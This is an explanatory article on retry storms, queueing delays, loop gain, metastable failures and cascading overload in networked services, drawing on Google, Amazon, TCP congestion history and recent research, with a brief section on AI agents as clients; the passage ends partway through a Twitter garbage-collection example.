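# Retry storms, synchronised load and cascading failure in automated systems

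## Queues, timeouts, retries and tight coupling

A retry storm is an overload that computers cause or prolong by repeating failed requests. It is one possible cause of a cascading failure. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from Google's handbook on running large services, defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback. Both happen in systems where many programs call one another over a network with no person in between, such as online shops, payment systems and cloud computing platforms. It is usually sensible for a single program to wait a while for an answer and ask again if none comes, but thousands of programs doing this together can cause an overload.

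### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone opens a shopping app and taps "my orders". The app, called the client, sends a request over the network to a server, the program that responds. A service is a group of such servers doing one job.

The server has a fixed number of workers, called threads, and a request that arrives when all of them are busy waits in a queue. In Google's example, each worker needs 100 milliseconds per request and the queue holds ten requests for every worker, so a request that takes the last place in the queue is finished after 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting. A server whose queue is full usually rejects new requests.

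A waiting client ties up memory and a network connection, and enough hung requests will exhaust both. So programmers set a timeout, the longest the client will wait before it treats the request as failed. If the timeout is too long, stuck requests tie up resources, but if it is too short, a small slowdown makes every client give up and try again. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes how the company usually chooses a timeout. Engineers decide what share of false alarms is tolerable, say 0.1%, then set the timeout at the delay that only the slowest 0.1% of calls exceed. Even so, one Amazon system with a timeout of about 20 milliseconds worked well except just after engineers deployed new servers, because the first requests also had to set up a secure connection, which alone took longer than 20 milliseconds.

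When the timeout expires, the request may have been lost, it may still be in the queue, or the server may have finished it and the reply may be on its way. The client cannot distinguish these cases and usually retries. This works well most of the time because failures in large systems are mostly partial (some requests fail while others succeed) or transient (they pass in a moment). Repeating a request to list orders is harmless, but repeating a request to place an order might buy the goods twice unless the programmers have made the operation idempotent, so that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once.

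The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because the client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. The extra load goes unnoticed when failures are rare, but when overload causes the failures, retries make the overload worse.

Servers can also waste work on requests that clients have abandoned. Unless the client sends its deadline with the request, the server cannot detect that the client has stopped waiting. Google gives the example of a request with a 10-second deadline that spends 11 seconds in the queue, so any further work on it is useless. An Amazon engineer compares this to a kitchen that keeps cooking for guests who have left, while the remaining guests wait even longer.

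A service's load is the work arriving per second, its capacity is the most work it can complete per second, and its headroom is the gap between them. Engineers often count all three in requests per second. This is convenient, but Google's *Handling Overload* warns against it because requests can differ enormously in the resources they need. A service can therefore run out of headroom with no rise in the number of requests, because each request takes more work. Amazon keeps enough headroom to lose a whole Availability Zone (one of the separate groups of data centres within a region) without adding any machines. It also adds capacity automatically as demand grows, but a sudden spike can do its damage before the new machines start.

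Goodput is the rate of useful work completed. In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, Amazon engineer Yanacek distinguishes it from throughput, which he defines as the total number of requests clients send per second. Goodput includes only the requests that are answered without errors and early enough for the client to use the response. A server can therefore be busy but have poor goodput if it is answering clients that have stopped waiting.

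The last distinction is between a service's data plane and its control plane. The data plane does the daily work for users, such as fetching a stored file. The control plane configures, starts and repairs the machinery, which includes creating the storage that holds the file. It normally handles far less traffic, so it runs on far fewer machines. The data plane's machines can easily overload it if they all call it at once, so Amazon typically has the control plane send information out to them instead. An overloaded control plane is particularly harmful during an outage, because the tools for ending the outage depend on it.

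AI agents are a newer kind of client. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. Ordinary software around the model, called the orchestrator, sends it a description of the task and a list of available tools. The model's output names a tool and its inputs, for instance a flight search for a given date. The orchestrator makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer. The model, the orchestrator, the tools and the services behind them make up the agent's toolchain. The airline's servers handle the flight search like any other request. Like the request from the shopping app, it can wait in a queue, time out and be retried. The model usually runs on a remote service too, so a job that makes ten tool calls one after another sends about twenty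 requests. Some tools, such as one that reads a file, run on the agent's own machine, but the Amazon Builders' Library advises setting a timeout even for calls between programs on the same machine.

### Why waiting time climbs near full capacity

The simplest model of a queue has one server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Requests come at random, at an average rate λ per second, and the server completes them at an average rate μ per second when it has work to do. The time each request needs is also random. Mathematicians call this the M/M/1 queue. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time a request spends in the system, waiting and service together, is

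W = 1/(μ − λ)

If a server can complete 10 requests a second and 5 arrive per second, a request takes 1/(10 − 5) = 0.2 seconds on average. If 9.5 arrive per second, it takes 1/(10 − 9.5) = 2 seconds, so not quite doubling the load makes the delay ten times as long.

A queue can shrink only when the server has spare capacity. Say a server handles 10 requests per second and a random burst leaves 10 waiting. At 5 arrivals per second, it has capacity for 5 extra requests each second and clears the backlog in about 2 seconds. At 9.5 arrivals per second, it has capacity for only half an extra request each second, so clearing the same backlog takes about 20 seconds, and another burst will probably arrive before it finishes. The server cannot save unused capacity from earlier in the day. *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026), a short tutorial on the model, points out that raising load from 80% to 90% of capacity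 adds more to the queue than raising it from 0% to 80%.

Averages understate the problem for clients with a timeout. In this model, the chance that a request takes longer than t seconds is e^(−(μ − λ)t). The table uses this formula to calculate goodput for the same server, assuming that clients wait one second, never retry, and leave abandoned requests in the queue.

| Requests arriving per second | Capacity in use | Mean time in system | Answers that come too late | Goodput per second |
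|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 s | 0.7% | 5.0 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 s | 14% | 6.9 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 s | 37% | 5.7 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 s | 61% | 3.7 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 s | 90% | 0.9 |

Goodput peaks at around 80% of capacity and then falls, even though load stays within capacity and the server completes every request. At 9.9 arrivals per second, the server is busy nearly all the time but produces almost no goodput.

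Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, acknowledges in *Latency Sneaks Up On You* that real services do not match the model exactly. He uses it to explain why delays creep back up after engineers have made a system faster. The business grows, or someone removes machines that now look unnecessary, and utilisation returns to where it was. A large pool of servers sharing one queue can run closer to full than a single server can before delays climb, so the tutorial's advice to stay below 80–85% is a rule for single servers and services that resemble them. Real machines can also perform worse than the model, which assumes that a server works at the same speed however long the queue. Yanacek reports that machines under heavy load spend more and more of their time switching between tasks and competing for shared resources, which reduces their capacity.

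Brooker states that the model contains no feedback, which is its most important simplification. Clients in the model send requests on their own schedule, whatever happens to earlier ones, whereas clients that retry send more requests when earlier ones fail.

### Feedback loops and loop gain

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to where it started. In a retry storm, slow responses cause timeouts, timeouts cause retries, and retries add load, which slows responses further. Loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows in one trip round the loop.

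Suppose a brief network fault puts 100 extra requests into a service. They delay other requests, some of which time out and are retried. If the 100 extra requests lead to 50 retries, the loop gain is 0.5. The next trips around the loop add 25 and then about 12, and the disturbance dies away after about 200 extra requests in all. If the 100 lead to 120 retries, the loop gain is 1.2. The next trips add 144 and then 173, and the tenth adds 619. A disturbance dies away if the loop gain is below 1 and grows into an outage if it is above 1.

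A gain just below 1 is not comfortable either. With a loop gain of 0.9 the same 100 requests eventually become 1,000.

Loop gain also changes with load because of the queue. On the 10-a-second server, an extra half a request per second adds about 0.02 seconds to the mean time when 5 requests are arriving each second, and a full second when 9 are arriving. Clients with the same retry rule might therefore cause no trouble at night and a runaway at the afternoon peak, so a test run only at night could miss the problem. The growth stops when clients reach their limit on attempts, servers crash, or an operator cuts off the traffic. In some systems the overload then persists after its original cause has gone, which engineers call a metastable failure.

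Automatic scaling is a form of feedback that is meant to reduce overload rather than amplify it. When load rises, software starts more servers, and the load on each one falls. But a correction takes time to show up in the measurements, and a system that reacts strongly in the meantime will tend to overshoot, according to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. If the overshoot is larger than the original error, the swings grow until something limits them. For example, a service might be 10 servers short when its scaling software, still working from old measurements, starts 25. The service now has 15 too many, and if the software overcorrects in the same way, the service will end up more than 10 servers short.

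### Normal accidents and the reply

The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow asked whether some systems have accidents built into them. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, identifies two conditions for such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that small failures in separate parts can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and operators cannot understand as they happen. The second is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack or time to intervene.

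Even careful designers of a complex system will always miss some combination of small faults. People have time to understand and stop the resulting failure if the parts are loosely coupled, but in a tightly coupled system it spreads too fast for them. Perrow concluded that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. He did not think adding safety devices was a sure remedy, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He was willing to consider giving up a technology altogether where the possible harm was catastrophic.

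A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed with Perrow. They studied US nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, which met his conditions but seemed to operate safely. They called these high-reliability organisations. Later work by Karl Weick and colleagues attributed their good safety record to habits such as treating every small anomaly as a symptom of something larger, and letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions in an emergency, whatever their rank. On this account, organisation and practice can keep a dangerous system safe.

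Both camps accept that complexity and tight coupling can produce an accident, but they disagree about whether one must eventually happen. This is hard to settle with evidence, because if disasters are rare, either theory would predict a few decades without one, and a claim that an accident is inevitable is nearly impossible to refute if it gives no date. The two conditions are the more useful part of Perrow's theory here, because we can look for them in a system without deciding whether it is bound to fail.

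Networked services have a good deal of both tight coupling and complexity. Google describes how overload in one group of servers can spread to an entire service within a couple of minutes, because the software that redirects traffic away from failing machines acts so fast. Few on-call engineers can diagnose a fault in that time. The same chapter gives a plausible example of complexity. Poor settings for memory clean-up in one program use up its processor time. Requests take longer, so more are in progress at once, and they take up memory that would otherwise hold a cache of recent answers. With a smaller cache, more requests go through to a second service, which then runs out of capacity. The engineers see the second service failing, but it may belong to a different team that doesn't know about the first program's memory settings. Google thinks it unlikely that anyone would trace the full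 chain during the outage.

Perrow's theory does not fit computing perfectly, because engineers can add slack to a service far more easily than to a reactor, by paying for headroom or by having servers reject some requests so that they can answer the rest. They can also test a service until it fails, which nobody would do with a nuclear plant, and both Google and Yanacek urge them to do so because it is hard to predict how a service will fail. This gives the high-reliability side a better case in computing than it had with reactors, at least for teams that run the tests. Perrow's warning about safety devices still applies, and the retry is a good example of such a device. Programmers add retries to hide small faults, but retries also make the load on a service depend on how badly the service is already doing.

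## How retries multiply load

The retry amplification factor is the number of requests a service receives divided by the number it would receive if nobody retried. A factor of 2 means retries have doubled the load. The factor depends on how often calls fail, how many retries each caller allows, how many layers of callers retry, and whether one failed attempt makes the next more likely to fail.

### One layer of retries

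Suppose each call to a service fails with probability p, whatever happened to earlier calls, and the client allows n retries. The client always makes a first attempt. It makes a second only if the first fails, which has probability p, and a third only if both fail, which has probability p^2. The average number of attempts per request is therefore

1 + p + p^2 + … + p^n = (1 − p^(n+1))/(1 − p)

The short form comes from subtracting p times the sum from the sum itself. Every term cancels except 1 and −p^(n+1), so the sum times (1 − p) equals 1 − p^(n+1).

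With p = 0.5 and n = 3, the factor is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875. A request fails for good only if all n + 1 attempts fail, which has probability p^(n+1). The table shows the factor and this probability for a client that allows three retries.

| Calls that fail | Amplification factor | Requests that still fail after three retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1 in 10,000 |
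| 50% | 1.875 | 1 in 16 |
| 90% | 3.44 | about 2 in 3 |
| 100% | 4 | all |

Retries add only 1% to the load when 1% of calls fail, and they eliminate nearly all the failures. But if 90% of calls fail, retries more than triple the load, and two-thirds of requests still fail.

### Several layers of retries

In an example from Google, code in a user's browser calls a frontend, the frontend calls a backend, and the backend calls a database. The browser, the frontend and the backend each allow three retries, so each makes up to four attempts. If the database rejects every call, the backend calls it four times and then reports a failure to the frontend. The frontend treats this as one failed call and tries again, which leads to four more calls to the database. After four failed attempts, the frontend reports a failure to the browser, which also tries again. One tap by the user can produce 4 × 4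 × 4 = 64 calls to the database.

The Amazon Builders' Library gives a similar example in which five layers multiply load by 243. That is 3^5, so the example counts three attempts per layer. Three retries after a first attempt would give 4^5 = 1,024. Both companies advise programmers to retry at only one layer where they can.

The factor of 64 requires every call to the database to fail. If each call instead fails independently with probability p, retrying stops at the first success. The three layers then behave like a single client that allows 63 retries, and the factor is (1 − p^64)/(1 − p). This is about 2 at p = 0.5, 10 at p = 0.9 and 47 at p = 0.99.

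The factor is so low at p = 0.5 because few failures reach the upper layers. Half of the backend's calls fail, but all four of its attempts fail only 6.25% of the time, so the frontend's calls to the backend fail at that rate. The browser's calls to the frontend fail 0.0015% of the time. The factors for the three layers are 1.875, 1.067 and 1.00002, and their product is 2.

Mehan and Saluja (2026) give a much larger figure for the same case in their August preprint, *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*. Their bound for a chain of d services is ((1 − p^(n+1))/(1 − p))^d, which comes to 1.875^3 = 6.59 with three services, three retries and p = 0.5. Reaching it requires half the calls to fail at every layer, including the frontend and the backend as well as the database. Their opening example overlooks this requirement. In it, service A calls B, B calls C, and C fails half its requests,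 and they estimate that C may receive about nine times its normal traffic. That factor is 3 × 3, which requires every call to fail. If only C fails, and at random, the factor is about 2.

### Why overload pushes the factor up

The assumption that attempts fail independently holds for random network glitches but not for full queues. If a server rejects a request because its queue is full, the queue will probably still be full a tenth of a second later.

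The timing of failures can matter more than the failure rate. Two databases might each fail half their calls over an hour, with the same three layers of retries above them. One fails calls at random, so retries multiply its load by 2. The other works for half an hour and then rejects every call for half an hour. Each request makes one call in the first half-hour and 64 in the second, so retries multiply the load by 32.5 on average.

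Overload also raises p itself, because retries add to the load that causes the failures. Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025), in *RetryGuard*, model a service that can accept μ requests per second but receives λ new ones, with λ larger than μ. Clients make up to k attempts per request. If L is the total load including retries, the service rejects a share p = 1 − μ/L of it. From the single-layer formula, L = λ(1 − p^k)/(1 − p). Replacing 1 − p with μ/L and cancelling L leaves

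p^k = 1 − μ/λ

The left side is the share of requests that fail on all k attempts. The right side is the share of new requests that the service has no capacity for. Retries cannot reduce this share during a lasting overload, so p rises until the two sides match.

Retries can turn a small excess of requests into a large load. In another of Google's examples, a backend rejects everything above 10,000 requests per second, while its clients send 10,100 new requests per second and attempt each one up to ten times. The backend rejects 100 requests in the first second. Those requests return as retries in the next second, so the backend rejects 200, and then 300 in the third. Google's example ends there, but the formula gives the level at which the load stops growing. The rejection rate p rises to about 0.63 and the load to about 27,000 requests per second, so an excess of 1% eventually produces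 a load 2.7 times the backend's capacity. If clients made at most four attempts, the load would level off at about 14,600 requests per second.

This calculation leaves out the resources used to reject requests. Google warns that rejecting a simple lookup can use nearly as many resources as answering it. In that case, 17,000 rejections per second would take up most of the backend's capacity, and goodput would collapse.

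Tavori and colleagues also measured the effect in a small application running on Amazon Web Services (AWS), where a function writes records to a database. When traffic rises, the function gains capacity almost at once, but the database takes minutes. When they raised traffic by 200%, the database took nearly 20 minutes to catch up, and the function's average response time rose by as much as 2,000%. The extra delay disappeared when they repeated the experiment with retries turned off.

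They then compared retry settings during such an overload. AWS's oldest setting produced 2.09 retries per request, and its two newer ones produced 1.08 and 0.52. Their own tool, which turns retries off during sustained overload, produced 0.05. The service rejected between 18.8% and 19.8% of requests under every setting, so making forty times as many retries made little difference to the rejection rate. The researchers tested only one application and were evaluating their own tool, but the result matches their model's prediction.

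The usual remedy is to wait longer between attempts, known as backoff, but this helps less than it seems to. According to Brooker (2022), backoff reduces the load from a few clients that each send one request at a time, because it also delays their next request. With a large number of separate users, new users keep sending first requests even when others have backed off. Backoff then only moves the retries to a later time, which helps with a short spike but not with a long overload.

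### The retry rules programmers write

Retry settings partly determine how close real services come to these worst cases. Mehan and Saluja searched the code-sharing site GitHub for active projects involving microservices (small services that together make up an application) or distributed systems. They found 1,000 and analysed the first 200. Their software had collected the projects one language at a time, so all 200 were in Python, although nearly half of the 1,000 were in Go.

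A code search for typical retry patterns returned 162 matches. Removing 41 from documentation, examples and tests, and 8 duplicates, left 113 production configurations from 23 projects. Of these, 35 (31%) retry with no delay. Only 73 set a maximum number of retries, and 32 of those (44%) allow more than five. Only one configuration adds jitter, the randomness that stops clients from retrying in step. None of the 23 projects coordinates retries between services, so nothing in them would stop retries from multiplying across layers.

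The sample is lopsided, since one project supplied 23 of the 113 configurations and three projects supplied 44% of them. The search also missed projects that retry. Mehan and Saluja checked 30 of the 177 projects that had no match and found retry code in 10. They call this a false-negative rate of 33%, but it is the share of "no retries" results that were wrong. If a third of the 177 projects contain retries, the search found 23 projects that retry and missed about 59, or roughly 72% of the total. Most of the missed code was hand-written loops, which may have better or worse settings than the code they found.

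The survey also leaves out retries that a library performs by default. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a default mode with backoff, jitter and a retry quota, so a project can have jitter without any retry code of its own. Python projects may have benefited less than others, because Tavori and colleagues list an older mode as the default in AWS's Python library.

*If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (2024) analyses 70 reports of retry-related incidents in eight popular Java applications. Mistakes about whether to retry a given error were one of the main causes. The reports do not show how many Java programs use jitter.

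### Retries in a simulated five-service chain

Mehan and Saluja also simulated a chain of five services like those behind an online shop, ending in a database. Each service can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 500. The ordinary retry policy follows standard advice and retries up to three times, after waits of 100, 200 and 400 milliseconds plus jitter. The researchers ran each policy 100 times in each of three failure scenarios, and the table gives the average success rates.

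| Scenario | No retries | Ordinary retries | Adaptive budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service fails 50% of requests | 71.7% | 61.0% | 70.8% |
| Failures at two services climb from 10% to 70% | 65.4% | 55.1% | 64.4% |
| Three services fail 60% of requests | 55.4% | 41.5% | 54.9% |

Ordinary retries did worst in every scenario. According to Mehan and Saluja, this was because retries took places in the queue from new requests, failed attempts used up processing time, and many retries had no chance of succeeding when failure rates were high.

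The adaptive budget is the paper's own proposal, called Adaptive Retry Budgeting. Each service starts with a retry budget of 20% of its normal load and continuously estimates what share of its calls fail. Every second, it halves the budget if more than 30% of calls are failing and raises it, up to the 20% cap, if fewer than 5% are. A service also warns its callers when its queue is more than 80% full or its processor is more than 90% busy, and the callers then stop retrying and cut their budgets.

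Mehan and Saluja also tested a circuit breaker, a rule that stops all calls to a service for 30 seconds once half of them fail. It scored 63.7% in the second scenario and came within about one percentage point of their adaptive budget in all three scenarios. They acknowledge that the breaker is simpler and performs about as well. They prefer the budget because it reduces retries gradually, whereas a breaker can swing between fully open and fully closed.

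Neither method did better than having no retries, and the adaptive budget came close mainly because it rarely retried. Its algorithm also caps the chance of retrying a failed request at the current budget, so a client retries at most one failure in five even when the service is healthy. That would lose most of the benefit of retrying after brief faults. The simulation did not test this, because none of its three scenarios consists of brief faults.

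The amplification Mehan and Saluja measured was far below what their formula predicts. For three services that each fail 60% of requests, the formula gives (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216)^3 = 10.30, but the highest factor in the simulation was 1.34. This is mainly because the formula assumes unlimited queues, whereas the simulated services drop requests once their queues are full. A request dropped at the third service never reaches the fourth or fifth, so the multiplication stops there. Backoff also spreads the retries out, and the runs end before the load reaches the steady state the formula describes. Mehan and Saluja conclude that 10.30 is an upper bound and would be a poor forecast.

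If 1.34 is the peak at a single service, that service received 670 requests per second, and it is unclear why its queue would fill when its capacity is 1,000. Retries may be holding places in the queue for longer than the request counts suggest. The 55.4% success rate without retries is also hard to explain, because if three services in a row each failed 60% of requests throughout a run, only 0.4^3 = 6.4% of requests would get through. The failures must have covered only part of each run, or the rate counts something other than complete requests. The error margins of 0.1 percentage points show only that the simulator gives consistent results. The finding that ordinary retries can backfire fits the measurements by Tavori and colleagues, but the size of the loss needs independent confirmation.

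### When retries help

In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) simulated 100 clients calling a service that fails at random, at a rate that does not depend on load. Of the four strategies he compared, allowing three retries gave the highest success rate but added a lot of load.

Real services need spare capacity for that extra load. If only one service is failing, and its failures are independent, its load with retries stays below λ/(1 − p), no matter how many retries clients allow or how many layers send them. The load fits within capacity μ if p is below 1 − λ/μ, the share of capacity that is idle. A service running at 50% of capacity can absorb a failure rate of up to 50%, but at 90% it can absorb only 10%. Delays climb steeply near full capacity, so the safe failure rate is lower than 1 − λ/μ. Mehan and Saluja's first scenario is exactly at p = 1 −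 λ/μ, because the failing service has half its capacity idle and fails half its requests.

Retrying can make sense even during overload if only a few servers are affected. Google's clients retry immediately in that case, because the new attempt will probably reach a different server. If 5 servers out of 100 are overloaded, a retry has about a 95% chance of reaching a healthy one. If 95 are overloaded, the chance is only about 5%, so Google prefers to return an error.

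A client can't tell from one rejection whether only a few servers are overloaded or the whole data centre is, but several rejections in a row are strong evidence of the latter. If 5 out of 100 servers were overloaded, a request would hit three of them in a row only about once in 8,000 times. Google therefore stops after three attempts, assuming that the whole data centre is probably overloaded.

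## Why overload can outlast its trigger

A queue normally recovers from a burst because the server uses its spare capacity to work through the backlog. But services sometimes stay overloaded for hours after engineers have fixed the original problem, even at a load they handled easily the day before. Computer networks behaved like this before web services existed.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

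The Internet carries data in small blocks called packets. Most programs send them using TCP, a set of rules under which the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive and the sender resends any that go unacknowledged for too long. A machine called a gateway passes packets between networks and queues them when the outgoing line is busy.

*Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) explained how these rules could jam a network. A sudden load, such as a large file transfer, lengthens the queues so quickly that the senders' timeouts become too short. The senders then resend packets that are only late, and the copies lengthen the queues further. Eventually the gateways run out of memory and drop packets, and senders transmit every packet several times. Nagle called this "congestion collapse" and described it as a stable condition. His team at Ford Aerospace had deliberately pushed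 the company's own network into it and seen it persist, although he gives no measurements. He also warned that more memory in the gateways would make a collapse worse, because packets would wait longer before a gateway dropped them and more of the traffic would be duplicates.

In October 1986 the wider Internet had the first of a series of such collapses. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that throughput between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40, a factor of 800. These figures do not show whether the original cause had gone, so Nagle's experiment is better evidence that a collapse can sustain itself.

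Jacobson traced much of the problem to the software on the sending computers. The TCP specification suggested a timeout of twice the average round-trip time, which he estimated works only up to about 30% of capacity. Above that, senders start resending packets that are late but not lost. New connections also began with a large burst of packets. In a test between two workstations, a connection that began this way used only 35% of the available bandwidth and wasted the rest on retransmissions. It sent almost everything at least twice and some of the data five times.

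He described the feedback with a short equation:

L_i = N + γL_(i−1)

L_i is the average queue length in one time interval, N is the part due to new traffic, and γ is the fraction left over from the previous interval, including the retransmissions that the leftover traffic causes. If γ, the loop gain, is above 1, the queue grows exponentially until senders slow down at least as fast as the queue grows.

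In Jacobson's remedy, each connection starts with a single packet and doubles the number in transit with every round trip. When a packet times out, the sender halves the number it allows in transit, then raises it again by about one packet per round trip. The timeout also accounts for variation in round-trip times. In the workstation test, the gentler start eliminated the wasted retransmissions and raised useful throughput from 7 to 16 kilobytes per second. Jacobson's solution is still in use, according to *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a history from the US research network ESnet. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, from Systems Approach, describes some later versions that also slow down when delays rise, before any packets are lost.

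This remedy works because a TCP sender holds back new packets as well as repeats. A web service with millions of separate users can't control its load this way, because new users keep arriving. In a footnote to a revised version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels (1988) write that even exponential backoff cannot guarantee stability with an infinite number of users, but add that nobody has to deal with that many yet.

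### Stable, vulnerable and metastable states

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) distinguish the trigger, which first overloads a system, from the sustaining effect, a feedback loop that keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. They call the result a metastable failure. They consider the sustaining effect the root cause because many triggers can start the same loop, and fixing one doesn't stop the others from starting it.

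One of their examples is a web application that sends queries to a database. The database can answer about 300 queries per second, users generate 280, and the application retries each failed query once. Everything works until a brief fault interrupts the connection. If 2,800 queries are waiting when the fault ends, the database needs more than nine seconds to clear them. The application waits only one second for each answer, so new queries time out before the database reaches them, and the application sends them again. The database now receives 560 queries per second, half of them retries, and can answer only 300. The backlog therefore grows by 260 queries per second, although the fault is over and users are sending no more queries than before.

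Without retries, the database would have capacity for 20 extra queries per second and would clear the 2,800 in 140 seconds.

Retries alone are not enough to cause this. In the model by Tavori and colleagues, a service rejects excess requests immediately, so it would recover with 280 new queries and capacity for 300. The database in this example gets stuck because it uses its capacity on queries that the application has already abandoned. For overload to outlast its trigger, goodput has to fall below the rate of new requests, and something has to keep it there. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker describes the extreme case, in which the system completes plenty of work but goodput is zero.

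A small cut in traffic doesn't end the overload. If users send 200 queries per second instead of 280, retries bring the total to 400, which is still too many. The total fits within the database's capacity only when users send fewer than 150. An operator can also restart the database and empty its queue, after which it can handle 280 again. Brooker gives this as one reason why turning a system off and on again so often fixes it.

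Bronson and colleagues' three states follow from these numbers. Below 150 queries per second, the database is stable, meaning it recovers from a temporary overload without help. Between 150 and 300, it is vulnerable, meaning it works normally but a large enough trigger can push it into the metastable failure state. Answers are fast and errors are rare at both 140 and 280, so operators get little warning from the usual measurements that the database has become vulnerable.

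Brooker thinks the paper overstates its novelty, since control engineers, health-care researchers and others have long known about such problems. Engineers had also given them different names, such as "persistent congestion" and "death spirals". The paper's main contribution was to show that seemingly unrelated failures have the same structure.

### Triggers, amplification and the safe load

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) extended this account in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. A trigger can raise load, as when a celebrity's post draws a crowd, or reduce capacity, as when a rack of servers fails. The feedback that follows, which they call amplification, can also raise load, as retries do, or reduce capacity, so there are four combinations of trigger and amplification.

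| Trigger | Amplification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Load rises | Load rises further | A surge of users at Spotify, followed by retries |
| Capacity falls | Load rises | A database slows down for ten seconds and its clients retry |
| Load rises | Capacity falls | A load test at Twitter leaves servers busy cleaning up memory |
| Capacity falls | Capacity stays low | A cache loses its contents and timeouts prevent it from refilling |

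Load can also increase without retries, when the number of requests stays the same but each one takes more work. For instance, the software may write a long log entry whenever a request times out.

Huang and colleagues then derive a load below which a metastable failure cannot happen:

C_stable = C_norm/(w_L × w_C)

C_norm is the system's normal capacity. Amplification can multiply the load by at most w_L and divide the capacity by at most w_C. If retries can triple the load and capacity can halve, then w_L = 3, w_C = 2 and the safe load is a sixth of normal capacity.

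The proof uses the worst case after the trigger has gone. Amplification can raise the normal load, L_norm, to at most L_norm × w_L, and can reduce capacity to no less than C_norm/w_C. When L_norm < C_stable, multiplying both sides by w_L gives L_norm × w_L < C_norm/w_C. The largest possible load is then below the smallest possible capacity, so the system recovers.

If clients retry at most twice and capacity doesn't fall, w_L is 3 and the guarantee holds only for loads below a third of capacity. If retries are unlimited, w_L has no upper bound and no load is guaranteed safe. Retrying at several layers is almost as bad. In Google's three-layer example, w_L for the database is 64, so the guarantee covers only loads below 1.6% of the database's capacity.

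The formula guarantees recovery below C_stable, but a system above that threshold might still recover from every trigger. The model treats any load below capacity as healthy, although delays rise and goodput drops somewhat before load reaches capacity, so engineers would want some margin even below C_stable. For a large system, w_L and w_C are hard to work out in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulators and service emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable.

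### Why operators run above the safe load

Staying below a third of capacity means paying for three times as many servers as an ordinary day requires. Caches, which keep copies of popular answers, make a safe margin even more expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 per second, since only 300 of them reach the database. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach it. To be sure of surviving a cache failure, the operator would have to keep traffic below 300 requests per second, a tenth of what the service can handle with the cache.

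An overloaded database can also keep the cache empty. In a common design, the application looks for an item in the cache first. If the item isn't there, the application fetches it from the database and stores it in the cache. If the database is so slow that the fetch times out, the application has nothing to store. The next request for the same item also goes to the database, which stays too busy to answer in time.

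Huang and colleagues reproduced this with a small web application by deleting the most popular items from its cache and watching for up to an hour. At low traffic the application recovered even when they wiped the whole cache, but at higher traffic smaller losses prevented recovery. Raising the timeout from one second to two made the application less vulnerable, because more of the slow answers arrived in time to refill the cache, but a longer timeout also means clients take longer to detect requests that have really failed. Adding servers automatically may not help quickly enough, since losing a cache that answers 99% of requests multiplies the database's load by 100.

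Everyday measurements also encourage operators to take more risk. Brooker points out that an extra retry lowers the daily error rate, so it looks like an improvement to a team that reviews its figures weekly, even though it makes a small outage more likely to become a retry storm.

A system running above C_stable may stay overloaded after the trigger ends. The risk depends on how far above C_stable it runs, how large the trigger is and how long it lasts. Amplification takes time to build up, partly because clients don't retry until their first attempt times out. Huang and colleagues show that the system recovers if the combined amplification is still below C_norm/L_norm when the trigger ends. For the database that can answer 300 queries per second and receives 280, this ratio is 1.07, so recovery is guaranteed only if amplification is below 7%. If it receives 200, the limit is 50%.

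The researchers tested the effect of small differences on a MongoDB database with three copies of its data. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. They took away most of the processor time from the server holding the main copy, then restored it.

| Normal requests per second | Processor time removed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 s | Recovered |
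| 6,200 | 80% | 10 s | Did not recover |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 s | Recovered |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 s | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients were eventually sending about 20,000 requests per second, roughly three times the normal number, while goodput fell by about 90% to 600. The database was still stuck when the run ended, more than seven minutes after the researchers had restored its processor time. They present only one run for each setting, so chance may have affected exactly where the boundary fell. Still, a difference of one second or two percentage points can evidently determine whether a system close to its limit recovers, so an engineer who has seen it survive one fault can't rely on it surviving a similar one.

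### Garbage collection at Twitter

The paper describes an incident at Twitter, where two of the researchers worked, in which a rise in load set off a loop that reduced capacity. The service ran on Java's runtime software, which regularly searches memory for data the program no longer needs and frees the space. This process, called garbage collection, uses processor time and can pause the program.

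The trigger was a routine test that raised the service's load to a peak on a busy day. More requests were in progress at once, so the garbage collector had more live data in memory to examine. Garbage collection took longer and slowed the requests, so still more of them piled up.

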